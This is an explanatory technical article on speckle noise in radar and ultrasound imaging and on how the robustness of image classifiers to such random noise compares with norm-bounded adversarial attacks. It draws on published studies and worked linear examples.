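# Vision models under speckle and other physical noise, compared with norm-bounded attacks

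## What speckle is, and how robustness is defined

Speckle is the grainy pattern in images formed with coherent waves, such as radar, medical ultrasound and laser images. Waves from many small reflectors interfere with one another, making some pixels bright and others dark even where the scene is uniform. Speckle is therefore present in the data whenever vision models, the neural networks that classify images or outline objects in them, are used on such images. Much of the research on how reliable these models are studies norm-bounded attacks, in which someone changes an image to cause an error while keeping the size of the change below a fixed limit. Because speckle has no fixed limit and isn't chosen by anyone, comparing it with these attacks requires a statistical model of the noise and a definition of robustness that covers both.

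### From many echoes to one pixel

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes from a stretch of flight path into one high-resolution image of the ground. An ultrasound scanner builds its image from the echoes of sound pulses in tissue. The smallest patch that either instrument can distinguish from its neighbours is called a resolution cell. Each cell contains many structures too small to separate, such as the leaves, stems and clods in rough pasture or the fine structures in liver. Each structure returns a faint echo, and the instrument records only the sum.

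Write the k-th echo as a phasor, a complex number with amplitude aₖ and phase φₖ. With N scatterers in the cell, the received field is

A = (1/√N) · Σ aₖ exp(iφₖ).

An echo's phase depends on the length of the path out and back, and changing that length by one wavelength shifts the phase by a full circle. Every phase is therefore about equally likely in a cell full of scatterers. *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* (2020), an overview of methods for removing speckle, starts from this assumption. *Ad-hoc control of scattering for adaptive opaque lenses* (2017), a doctoral thesis in optics, adds the conditions that the scatterers' echoes are independent of one another and that strength and phase are independent within each echo.

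The sum is then a random walk in the plane, N short steps in random directions. By the central limit theorem the real and imaginary parts of A approach independent Gaussian variables as N grows, each with mean zero and variance σ². The amplitude r = |A| is the length of a vector with two such components, and it follows the Rayleigh distribution:

p(r) = (r/σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²).

Intensity is the squared amplitude, I = r². The change of variable turns the Rayleigh distribution into an exponential one with mean μ = 2σ²:

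p(I) = (1/μ) · exp(−I/μ).

Joseph Goodman worked out this theory for laser light. According to *Basic concept and clinical applications of quantitative ultrasound (QUS) technologies*, Burckhardt verified the Rayleigh distribution on clinical ultrasound data, and Wagner examined when it applies.

Speckle contrast is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. For an exponential variable the two are equal, giving a contrast of 1, which marks speckle as fully developed. So in a raw radar image of a uniform field, the noise is as large as the signal, and the most likely value of any pixel is close to zero. The intensity is usually written in multiplicative form as I = x·s, where x is the reflectivity of the surface and s is an exponential variable with mean 1, so the fluctuations are twice as large where the scene is twice as bright.

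Radar engineers reduce speckle by averaging L independent measurements, or looks, of the same patch. The average of L unit-mean exponential variables follows a gamma distribution, which *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022) gives as

p(s) = (Lᴸ/Γ(L)) · sᴸ⁻¹ · exp(−Ls).

With L looks, the gamma-distributed speckle factor has mean 1 and variance 1/L, so the noise-to-signal ratio is 1/√L. Using 16 looks instead of one cuts the noise to a quarter, but usually makes the resolution coarser. In *A Practical Solution for SAR Despeckling With Adversarial Learning Generated Speckled-to-Speckled Images*, Yuan, Guan and colleagues (2019) multiplied 100 optical aerial photographs by gamma speckle at 1, 4 and 16 looks. They then measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a higher value means a closer match to the clean original. The percentages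 in the table follow from the gamma density.

| Looks (L) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Pixels below half their true value | Pixels above twice their true value | PSNR of the speckled photographs (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 39% | 14% | 11.1 dB |
| 4 | 0.50 | 14% | 4% | 15.2 dB |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.07% | 20.7 dB |

These ratios hold for intensity. Some SAR products store amplitude instead, which for a single look follows a Rayleigh distribution with a ratio of only about 0.52. The same radar data can therefore look about half as noisy when stored as amplitude, so a quoted noise level is ambiguous unless the study says which quantity the pixels hold.

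The derivation needs many scatterers and no dominant one. *Statistical properties of speckle patterns for a random number of scatterers* (2023) lists the ways it can fail: too few scatterers, phases that depend on one another, or phases that cluster around one value, in which case the amplitude follows a Rice distribution. Natural land cover mostly satisfies Goodman's conditions. A vehicle often does not, because a few metal corners can supply most of the echo, so the model describes the ground around a tank better than the tank itself. In ultrasound, regular tissue structure adds a steady component and pushes the statistics from Rayleigh towards Rice, according to *Assessment of Homodyned K Distribution Modeling Ultrasonic Speckles from Scatterers*, and clinical devices already use the degree of departure from Rayleigh as a sign of inhomogeneous tissue. A network that learned to ignore all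 speckle in a scan would therefore lose some evidence about the tissue.

### Grains larger than a pixel

Pixels in a stored image are often smaller than the resolution cell, so neighbouring pixels contain echoes from many of the same scatterers. Their speckle is therefore positively correlated and appears as grain.

The Siegert relation describes this exactly. For fully developed speckle, the normalised covariance of intensity between two points equals the squared magnitude of the field correlation between them. Resolution determines the field correlation and therefore the grain size. *Non-invasive super-resolution imaging through scattering media using highly nonlinear labels* (2025) uses the relation to treat a large region as a set of independent grains, whose number is roughly the region's area divided by the correlation area. If each grain covers three pixels by three, an image of 224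 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, has 50,176 pixels but only about 5,600 independent samples of speckle.

In ultrasound, a speckle grain is about the size of the point spread function, the blur that the scanner makes of a single point. That blur changes with depth, so the speckle statistics change from the top of the image to the bottom, as *Blind Source Parameters for Performance Evaluation of Despeckling Filters* notes.

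### Log compression, and why a scan differs from a radar image

Radar intensities span such a wide range that, on a linear scale, a few strong reflectors would leave the rest of the image black. Taking the logarithm compresses the range and makes speckle additive, since log(x·s) = log x + log s. The speckle term, log s, follows a Fisher-Tippett distribution, whose mean and variance depend on the number of looks and no longer on the brightness of the scene. Its standard deviation is about 5.6 decibels at one look, 2.3 at four and 1.1 at sixteen.

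Speckle is additive after the logarithm, but it is not Gaussian. The logarithm stretches small values and squeezes large ones, so the distribution's long tail moves from the bright side to the dark side. The mean of log s is also below zero, by 2.5 decibels at one look, so averaging a log image gives a result that is too dark.

*Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) prepares SAR images for a target classifier with the mapping I = log₁₀(1 + cA) / log₁₀(1 + c), where A is the amplitude, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and c is 1,000. Over most of the range, doubling the amplitude raises the output by about 0.1, whether the pixel was dim or bright, so multiplicative noise becomes approximately additive. The conversion fails in the darkest areas, where radar shadows lie. Below an amplitude of roughly 0.001, the 1 in 1 + cA dominates, so the curve is nearly straight and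 the noise stays multiplicative.

*Assessment of Early Breast Cancer Response to Chemotherapy with Ultrasound Radiomics* describes how an ultrasound scanner produces a greyscale B-mode image. The scanner amplifies late echoes more than early ones to compensate for losses in tissue (time gain compensation), extracts the signal's envelope (its amplitude), and compresses the envelope logarithmically. A B-mode pixel is thus the logarithm of a roughly Rayleigh variable. On a display that spreads 60 decibels over 256 grey levels, fully developed speckle has a standard deviation of about 24 levels in both dark and bright tissue, though commercial scanners often smooth the image further, which lowers that figure. In a SAR intensity image, by contrast, the fluctuations grow in proportion to brightness. Speckle is therefore multiplicative in the SAR image and the ultrasound envelope, but not in the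 displayed B-mode image.

### The Gaussian shortcut

Machine-learning studies often replace all this with one line:

x' = x + x·n, with n drawn from a Gaussian distribution N(0, σ²), independently for every pixel.

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), which presents a method for inspecting the inner layers of neural networks, uses this formula for one of the five kinds of noise it adds to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The simplified formula keeps one true feature of speckle, that the noise grows with the brightness of the pixel, but omits several others.

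For a neural network, the most consequential simplification is treating the noise in each pixel as independent. A convolutional layer takes weighted sums over small patches, and averaging nine pixels with independent noise cuts the noise's standard deviation to a third, while averaging nine pixels inside a single grain hardly reduces it. Independent noise is therefore much easier to filter out than real speckle of the same variance. Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues (2026) partly correct this in the robustness test for *US-JEPA*, a model trained on about five million ultrasound frames. They smooth the Gaussian noise with a kernel before multiplying, and enlarge the kernel as severity rises to imitate coarser grains. Their σ is 0.35 at the lowest of three severities and 1.05 at the highest, but these values describe the noise before smoothing, which also shrinks the noise unless it is rescaled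 afterwards.

The shortcut also gets the shape of the distribution wrong. Matching single-look speckle requires σ = 1, which makes the factor 1 + n negative in 16% of pixels. No instrument can record the resulting negative intensities, and software usually clips them to zero. True single-look speckle exceeds four times its mean in 1.8% of pixels, compared with 0.13% for the Gaussian version. The error shrinks with averaging: 2.3% of the factors are negative at four looks and almost none at sixteen, where the gamma distribution of true speckle is only mildly skewed. For heavily averaged radar images, the Gaussian shape is a fair approximation, and the missing correlation is the larger error.

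When the test image comes from a radar or a scanner, the "clean" x in the formula already contains speckle. Multiplying a single-look image by a second, independent factor of unit variance gives a relative variance of (1 + 1)(1 + 1) − 1 = 3, and a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.73. No number of looks produces that ratio. The test then measures how a model performs when speckle is applied twice, which is harsher than anything it would meet in use and has a different distribution. The ultrasound frames that Radhachandran and colleagues use are display images, so the multiplicative factor is applied after log compression has already changed the image. They call their corruptions synthetic proxies and leave real differences between scanners to future work.

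Starting from an ordinary photograph avoids the double speckle, and researchers do this because truly clean SAR images hardly exist. But Yuan and colleagues point out that photographs differ from radar images in their distribution of grey levels and in their spatial correlation. They trained their own despeckling network on real images from the Sentinel-1 radar satellite, and a rival network, SAR-DRN, on speckled photographs. On artificially speckled photographs at one look, their network barely beat SAR-DRN, with a PSNR of 25.5 against 25.3 decibels. The gap was wide on uniform patches of two real radar images, where their network reached an equivalent number of looks, which rises as a patch becomes smoother, of 203 and 135 against 79 and 52 for SAR-DRN. The two networks also differ in architecture and training method, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the photographs, but the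 result on simulated speckle did not predict the result on real speckle.

### Norms and norm-bounded attacks

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as stable performance under changes in the target, under environmental effects such as speckle, and under interference such as adversarial perturbations or jamming. These are reasonable goals for a radar system, but the definition is too broad for measurement because random and deliberate disturbances need different tests.

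Researchers who study deliberate disturbances start by measuring their size. Let δ = x' − x be the list of changes to the pixel values. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|. Its ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, max|δᵢ|. A disturbance can change every pixel slightly under an ℓ∞ limit, or change a few pixels a lot under an ℓ1 limit.

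A norm-bounded attack searches for a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε that makes the model err. A common budget on photographs is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which allows each pixel to change by up to eight grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. People rarely notice changes this small. If every pixel of a single-channel 224 by 224 image with values between 0 and 1 changes by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 7.

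Speckle is much larger on the same scales. From I = x·s, the change is δ = x(s − 1), and its expected squared ℓ2 norm is ‖x‖₂²/L. At one look, the ℓ2 norm of the change is therefore about equal to that of the image, or around 112 for an even grey image of value 0.5 before clipping. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is unbounded, and the brightest of 50,176 independent single-look pixels will typically reach about eleven times the mean. On a B-mode display, one standard deviation of speckle is 24 grey levels, already three times the usual attack budget. The larger disturbance is not necessarily the more harmful one, because an attacker chooses the direction of the change, while the direction of speckle is random.

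Most attackers choose the perturbation using the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces and that is high when the model errs. The one-step gradient attack (the fast gradient sign method) computes this gradient with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss). This requires one backward pass through the network. Because the attack uses a linear approximation of the loss, it can miss nearby inputs that the model gets wrong.

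Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point. After each step it moves the image back to the nearest point within the allowed distance ε of the original. It is slower but considerably stronger, and researchers use it as a standard test.

At each step of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model, commonly with PGD, and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. The goal is to find model weights that minimise the average of the largest loss the attacker can cause within the budget. The model learns to resist attacks under the norm and ε used in training, but whether it also becomes more robust to blur or speckle has to be tested.

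### Worst case, average case and proof

Any claim of robustness refers to a perturbation class, which is either a set of possible changes or a probability distribution over them. Each kind of class leads to a different definition of robustness.

A model has worst-case robustness at an image x, for a set S of changes, if it gives the correct label under every change δ in S. This standard is appropriate when an adversary can search S for a change that causes an error.

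A model has average-case robustness for a distribution D if it gives the correct label with probability at least 1 − α when δ is drawn from D, for some small α. A model that errs once in a million draws of speckle can meet this standard, but even one such error violates the worst-case standard.

If a model is worst-case robust on S and a random draw of the noise lands in S with probability q, the model is right with probability at least q. This guarantee is strong when q is close to one. When q is close to zero, it is of little use, even though the model may in fact handle the noise well. High accuracy under random noise does not in general imply worst-case robustness, because there may still be rare, harmful changes that an attacker could find.

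A tester can estimate average-case robustness by sampling noise, counting the errors, and attaching a confidence interval to the error rate. Sampling cannot establish worst-case robustness, and attacks give only an upper bound on it. If a model keeps 50% accuracy under PGD, its true worst-case accuracy is at most 50%, and a better attack may show it to be lower. Robustness measured by the attacks a tester happened to try is called empirical robustness.

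Certified robustness gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof that the prediction for a given image stays the same throughout a stated perturbation class, and the certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which the proof holds. Some certificates follow exactly from the network's weights. Others rely on random sampling and hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label, gives certificates of this second kind. The lower bound is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a large enough certified radius. True worst-case accuracy lies between this bound and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

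A certificate covers only its own class of perturbations unless a further argument extends it. Robustness transfers when it is gained or proved for one class and also holds for another. Proving transfer requires a mathematical connection between the two classes, such as a proof that one contains the other. For example, extending a proof about x + x·n with independent Gaussian n to single-look radar speckle would require accounting for the exponential tail and the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

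## Why random noise must be much larger than an attack to cause an error

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. The surface between two regions is the decision boundary, and a disturbance causes an error when it moves the image across it. The ℓ2 distance from the image to the nearest point of the boundary is the size of the smallest successful attack. An attacker can move the image straight toward that point. Random noise is spread over every direction, and only the part directed toward the boundary moves the image closer to it.

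### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

This example uses an invented linear classifier with the score wᵀx + b and a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, so d = 10,000. Every weight is 0.01, which gives w an ℓ2 norm of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. The image has a score of 1, and the label flips when the score falls to zero. Because w has unit norm, the image lies at distance 1 from the boundary. The error rates below are calculated from this example, not measured on a real network.

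An attacker subtracts 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, from each of 10,000 pixels, so the attack has norm 1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but because they all lower it, the total drop is 1.

If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel, some pixels raise the score, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. The total change in the score is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖ = σ, so the error rate is Φ(−1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% requires 1/σ = 2.33, or σ = 0.43. The norm of the noise is then about σ√d = 43, which is 43 times the norm of the attack, and a typical pixel changes by 110 grey levels. At norm 100, which is √d times the distance to the boundary, the error rate is 16%.

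### The general result and its conditions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this. They choose a random subspace of dimension m in the d-dimensional image space and look for the smallest change within it that alters the label. This change is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. When m = d, the subspace is the whole space and the change is the ordinary adversarial perturbation. When m = 1, the subspace is a single random line through the image, which is their model of random noise, and the factor is √d. They call the cases in between semi-random noise, where the subspace is random but an adversary picks the worst change inside it.

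For a linear classifier with unit weight vector w, the shortest change within a random m-dimensional subspace that reaches the decision boundary lies along the projection of w onto that subspace. Its length is the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the projection. Projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random unit vector onto m fixed coordinates. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so the squares of m of them add up to about m/d. The projection therefore has length about √(m/d), and the required change is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary.

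With m = 100 in the example, a worst-case change needs norm 10. An adversary who controls only 1% of the dimensions, picked at random, therefore needs a change ten times larger than an unrestricted attack, rather than a hundred times larger. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier highly vulnerable to attacks is also vulnerable to noise that is overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial.

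The factor is precise when m is large but loose when m = 1, because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary. In the linear example, half the random lines reach the boundary within a distance of 148, and one in twenty reaches it within 51.

Real decision boundaries are curved, and the theorem applies only if the curvature is small enough. At each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball inside each class's region that touches the boundary at that point, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature κ is the inverse of the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. The theorem requires κ times the distance to the boundary to be at most 0.2·m/d, divided by a further constant that is never below 1. If that holds for every class close enough to matter, the linear result still holds, with extra factors of 0.875 on the lower bound and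 1.45 on the upper bound.

The proof replaces the boundary with its tangent plane at the point nearest the image and applies the linear result to that plane. Two balls of radius 1/κ, one on each side, limit how far the true boundary can bend away from the plane. A line that meets the plane at a shallow angle travels far before reaching it, which gives the boundary more room to bend, so the curvature condition is strictest for m = 1. In that case, with d = 10,000, the radius of curvature must be at least 50,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

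The curvature condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, so a corner where three regions meet does not violate it. A crease in the boundary between two classes does, because its curvature is infinite under this definition. Many networks are piecewise linear and have such creases, where flat pieces of the boundary join at an angle. For these networks the theorem is at best a guide, and the evidence has to come from measurement.

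Fawzi and colleagues made that measurement on LeNet, a small early network, with handwritten MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with ImageNet photographs. They averaged over 1,000 images for each network. In random subspaces with one hundredth of the full dimension, the smallest harmful change was on average 4% to 10% larger than √(d/m) predicts. Results for individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 34% for the digits and 6% to 8% for ImageNet. These tests stop at m = d/100, where an adversary attacking an ImageNet photograph can still use more than a thousand dimensions. For a single random direction, where the factor is about 400, the paper shows one example, a photograph of a cauliflower with clearly visible noise.

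Small random noise can still cause errors across a test set, because some images lie very close to the boundary. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, applied six kinds of almost invisible random noise to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One of the six had an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, a common budget for attacks. On average, the noise raised the error rate of an ordinarily trained network from 23.2% to about 26%, a relative increase of 12.4%. These images have d = 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55, and noise of norm 0.5 should mostly flip images within about 0.01 of the boundary.

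### Speckle with the same norm and a different covariance

Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance is equally strong in every direction, and speckle is not. Let C be the covariance matrix of the noise, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between pixels i and j. The change in the score, wᵀδ, has variance wᵀCw. If that change is approximately normal, an image at distance r from a flat boundary with unit normal w has the error rate

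Φ(−r / √(wᵀCw)).

The expected squared norm of the noise is the sum of the diagonal entries of C, so two kinds of noise can have the same expected squared norm even if they differ in every off-diagonal entry.

For speckle averaged over L looks, the multiplicative model gives Cᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼρᵢⱼ/L, where xᵢ is the true brightness of pixel i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the speckle at pixels i and j. If every pixel in the example is 0.5 and L = 4, the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise across the image has a norm of about 25. If the speckle is independent between pixels, wᵀCw = 0.0625, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.25. The boundary is four standard deviations away, so the error rate is about 0.003%.

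Next divide the image into 400 grains of five by five pixels, and let all 25 pixels in a grain share one speckle value. The norm is still about 25. Within a grain, however, the pixels no longer cancel one another, and their weights add up to 0.25 before squaring. The variance becomes

wᵀCw = 400 × 0.25² × 0.0625 = 1.56,

which is 25 times as large as before. The standard deviation is 1.25, the boundary is only 0.8 standard deviations away, and the error rate is about 21%. Both error rates use the normal approximation. With equal weights an exact calculation from the gamma distribution is also possible, and it gives the same rounded values. To bring the error rate back to 0.003%, a radar would have to average 100 looks instead of four.

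Coarse grain can also make speckle less harmful. If the weights alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 like the squares of a chessboard, the 25 weights in a grain almost cancel, leaving a sum of ±0.01, and errors practically disappear.

Brightness also affects the error rate, because speckle is strongest where the scene is bright. If a quarter of the pixels have value 1 and the rest 0, the norm of four-look speckle is still 25, but a classifier that puts all its weight on the bright pixels has an error rate of about 2% even when the speckle is independent. This arrangement is plausible in radar, where a bright target stands on a dark background.

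| Disturbance and classifier | Norm | Standard deviation of the score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack along w | 1 | none | reaches the boundary |
| Independent Gaussian noise, equal weights | 43 | 0.43 | 1% |
| Independent speckle (L = 4), equal weights | 25 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| Speckle in grains of 25 pixels, equal weights | 25 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Speckle in grains of 25 pixels, alternating weights | 25 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
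| Independent speckle, all weight on the bright quarter | 25 | 0.50 | 2% |

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the √d result to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix C, including correlated noise. This does not rule out the 21% error rate, because the extension assumes that the weight vector w is random and therefore unrelated to the pattern of the noise. Averaged over all directions of w, the variance wᵀCw equals the sum of the diagonal of C divided by d. In the example, that is 0.0625 whatever the size of the grains, and the error rate is again a few thousandths of a percent. A trained network's weights are fitted to images, whose edges and surfaces extend over many neighbouring pixels, so there is little reason to expect them to be random with respect to the grain.

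For a trained network, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels takes the place of w, at least near the image. Coarse grain concentrates noise in low spatial frequencies, so the harm from coarse speckle depends on how much of that gradient varies slowly across the image. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, using filtered Gaussian noise at a fixed ℓ2 norm of 8. The ordinarily trained network was more robust to noise confined to low frequencies, while adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise improved robustness to high-frequency noise. The pattern also depends on the data. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while a network for photographs of house numbers was sensitive only to low ones.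 Grain size alone is therefore not enough to predict whether speckle will be worse than independent noise.

### What errors in noise reveal about nearby errors

The linear formula also works in reverse. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at rate α, a flat boundary must lie at distance −σΦ⁻¹(α) from the image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this to argue that a network's errors in random noise already imply other errors close to the clean image. The paper was responding to researchers who found it strange that a network could classify an image correctly and fail on an almost identical copy.

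In their example, the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, and the formula puts the nearest error 0.23 from the clean image. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical noisy image lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. The formula also implies that a network with a low but nonzero error rate in noise still has an error close to the clean image. Even at σ = 0.6, the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5 away.

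To test whether real networks behave like this, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies of each test image are misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained ordinarily, some trained on Gaussian noise, and one trained adversarially. Most test images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and the nearest errors found for that network were farther away than its performance in noise implied. The measured distances are only upper limits because PGD can miss closer errors, and the search stopped at distance 1.

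The formula predicts the scale of the distances across a test set much better than the distance for a single image, where it can be far off. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted an error at 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted 0.246 for one wrong label, and the attack reached that label at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong label found a different one at only 0.024.

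Ford and colleagues also give a proof that needs no assumption about the network. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets that contain a given share of a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) is farthest from the rest of the distribution. So if a network errs on a share α of noisy images, with α below one half, then whatever shape the errors form, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(α). The measured distances for five networks came close to this limit.

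The proof limits the distance from a noisy image to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean image. Suppose a classifier in 10,000 dimensions errs only on images more than 43.7 away from a certain clean image. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.43 has a norm of about 43, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is 0.7 from an error, within the limit of 1, while the clean image is 43.7 from one. Errors in noise can be related to attacks on clean images only if the decision boundary is nearly flat, and this flatness is an empirical finding about particular networks.

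The linear assumption fails for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which Ford and colleagues treat as a special case. The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, making each pixel nearly black or nearly white, which removes small changes. It resists small ℓ∞ attacks but was less accurate than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise (78% against 97% at σ = 0.3). Training a network to resist norm-bounded attacks may therefore also make it less accurate under speckle.

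Accuracy in Gaussian noise has also been a useful check on defences against attacks. Several published defences had seemed to stop attacks only because they hid the gradient from the attacker. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, as Ford and colleagues would expect of a defence that does not move the decision boundary.

### Noise of equal energy in different patterns

In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) compared patterns of noise directly. They studied batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales the values inside a network using statistics from a batch of examples. They prove that in some networks with these layers, the effect of a tiny input change grows exponentially with depth, even though no single layer has large weights. The change in their construction raises the rank of the input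 matrix, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build it.

From this they predict that noise which adds new patterns to an image should do more harm than noise which only strengthens or weakens patterns already there. They treat the image as a matrix of pixels and compare four kinds of noise:

- Pixel noise draws an independent Gaussian value for every pixel.
- Row noise and column noise draw one value per row or column and add it to every pixel in that line.
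- Same-subspace noise changes only the singular values of the matrix, which are the strengths of its existing patterns.

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the experiments rescale every sample to the same ℓ2 norm, σ√(28·28), before clipping pixels to the valid range. They use small convolutional networks for these two datasets, in matched versions with and without batch normalization, and a pretrained 56-layer residual network with batch normalization for CIFAR-10. They include no speckle, no radar or ultrasound images, and no adversarially trained networks.

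Same-subspace noise did the least damage on all three datasets. Accuracy and confidence generally fell earlier under pixel, row and column noise. Networks with batch normalization often held up at low noise and then dropped sharply, especially on MNIST, while the versions without it declined more gradually. Soleymani and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no accuracies in the text, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

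The experiments are good evidence that noise of equal energy can have unequal effects, but weaker evidence that rank is the cause. Row and column noise were among the harmful kinds, yet they have rank one and, in the paper's measurements, often left the effective rank of the image unchanged or lowered it. Correlation is another possible explanation. In the linear example, row noise with norm 25 moves 100 pixels together and gives an error rate of 34%, compared with 0.003% for independent noise of the same norm. The theorem also concerns a matrix with one row per example in a batch, whereas the experiments measure the rank of a single image. Clipping can also remove more energy from one pattern than from another, which further complicates the comparison.

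In a separate experiment in the same paper, Soleymani and colleagues built small normalized networks according to their theory and followed pairs of nearby inputs through many layers. The distance between specially constructed pairs grew exponentially with depth, while the distance between pairs that differed by random Gaussian noise stayed almost flat, even at the 95th percentile.

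## Adversarially trained classifiers tested on random noise

If a decision boundary is nearly flat, the image's distance from it determines how large either an attack or random noise must be to cause an error. Adversarial training that pushes the boundary away should then also improve robustness to noise. Several groups tested this on ordinary photographs between 2019 and 2022 and at first reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from how large an attack they used in training and whether they averaged the results on noise with results on fog, contrast and other disturbances.

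### The corruption benchmarks

Most of these tests use image sets that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019 with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 synthetic corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of standard datasets. ImageNet-C holds the corrupted ImageNet photographs and CIFAR-10-C the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The corruptions come in four groups:

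- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (random variation in the number of photons that reach a sensor) and impulse noise (scattered pixels with wrong values).
- Blur: defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion.

The benchmark leaves four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) out of its main score so that developers can tune their methods on them. It generates speckle with the Gaussian approximation.

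In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured an average ℓ2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and those with Gaussian noise of 2.19 at the lowest severity and 5.34 at the highest. Across the 3,072 values in an image, these distances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.10, or 10 to 25 grey levels. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is much stronger, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.38, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) report in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. On a mid-grey pixel, the strongest CIFAR-10 noise matches speckle averaged over 25 looks, while the strongest ImageNet-C noise matches speckle at fewer than two looks.

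The usual score is accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed the mean corruption error, which divides the error rate on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network, so that hard corruptions don't dominate the average. A relative version counts only the errors a corruption adds to those made on clean images. Kireev and colleagues warn that a model that gives every image the same label gets a perfect score on this version.

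### Two negative answers

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They considered ImageNet-C unbalanced because it has several kinds of noise and blur but no rotations, translations or occlusions, so they built their own set of ten perturbations. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. Four of the networks also trained on attacked images, each with a different gradient attack. The attack budget varied at random between about 1 and 13 grey levels. They measured robustness as a network's accuracy on perturbed images divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

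Averaged over the ten disturbances, the ordinary network scored 0.85 and the adversarially trained networks 0.84 or 0.85. The separate scores look quite different:

| Disturbance | Ordinary network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Defocus blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
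| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |

Adversarial training removed at least half of the loss caused by noise and blur, but it made the networks more sensitive to contrast, brightness and position. The mean stayed level because these gains and losses happened to cancel in this set of ten. The same networks would have shown a benefit if the set had included more noises and blurs. "Independent" is therefore a poor description of the results under noise, where all four networks improved.

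The evidence that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are independent is stronger for networks trained on noise and tested against attacks. A network trained on all ten everyday disturbances, including noise, reached a mean score of 0.97 on them. Under a PGD attack by someone who knew its weights, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network.

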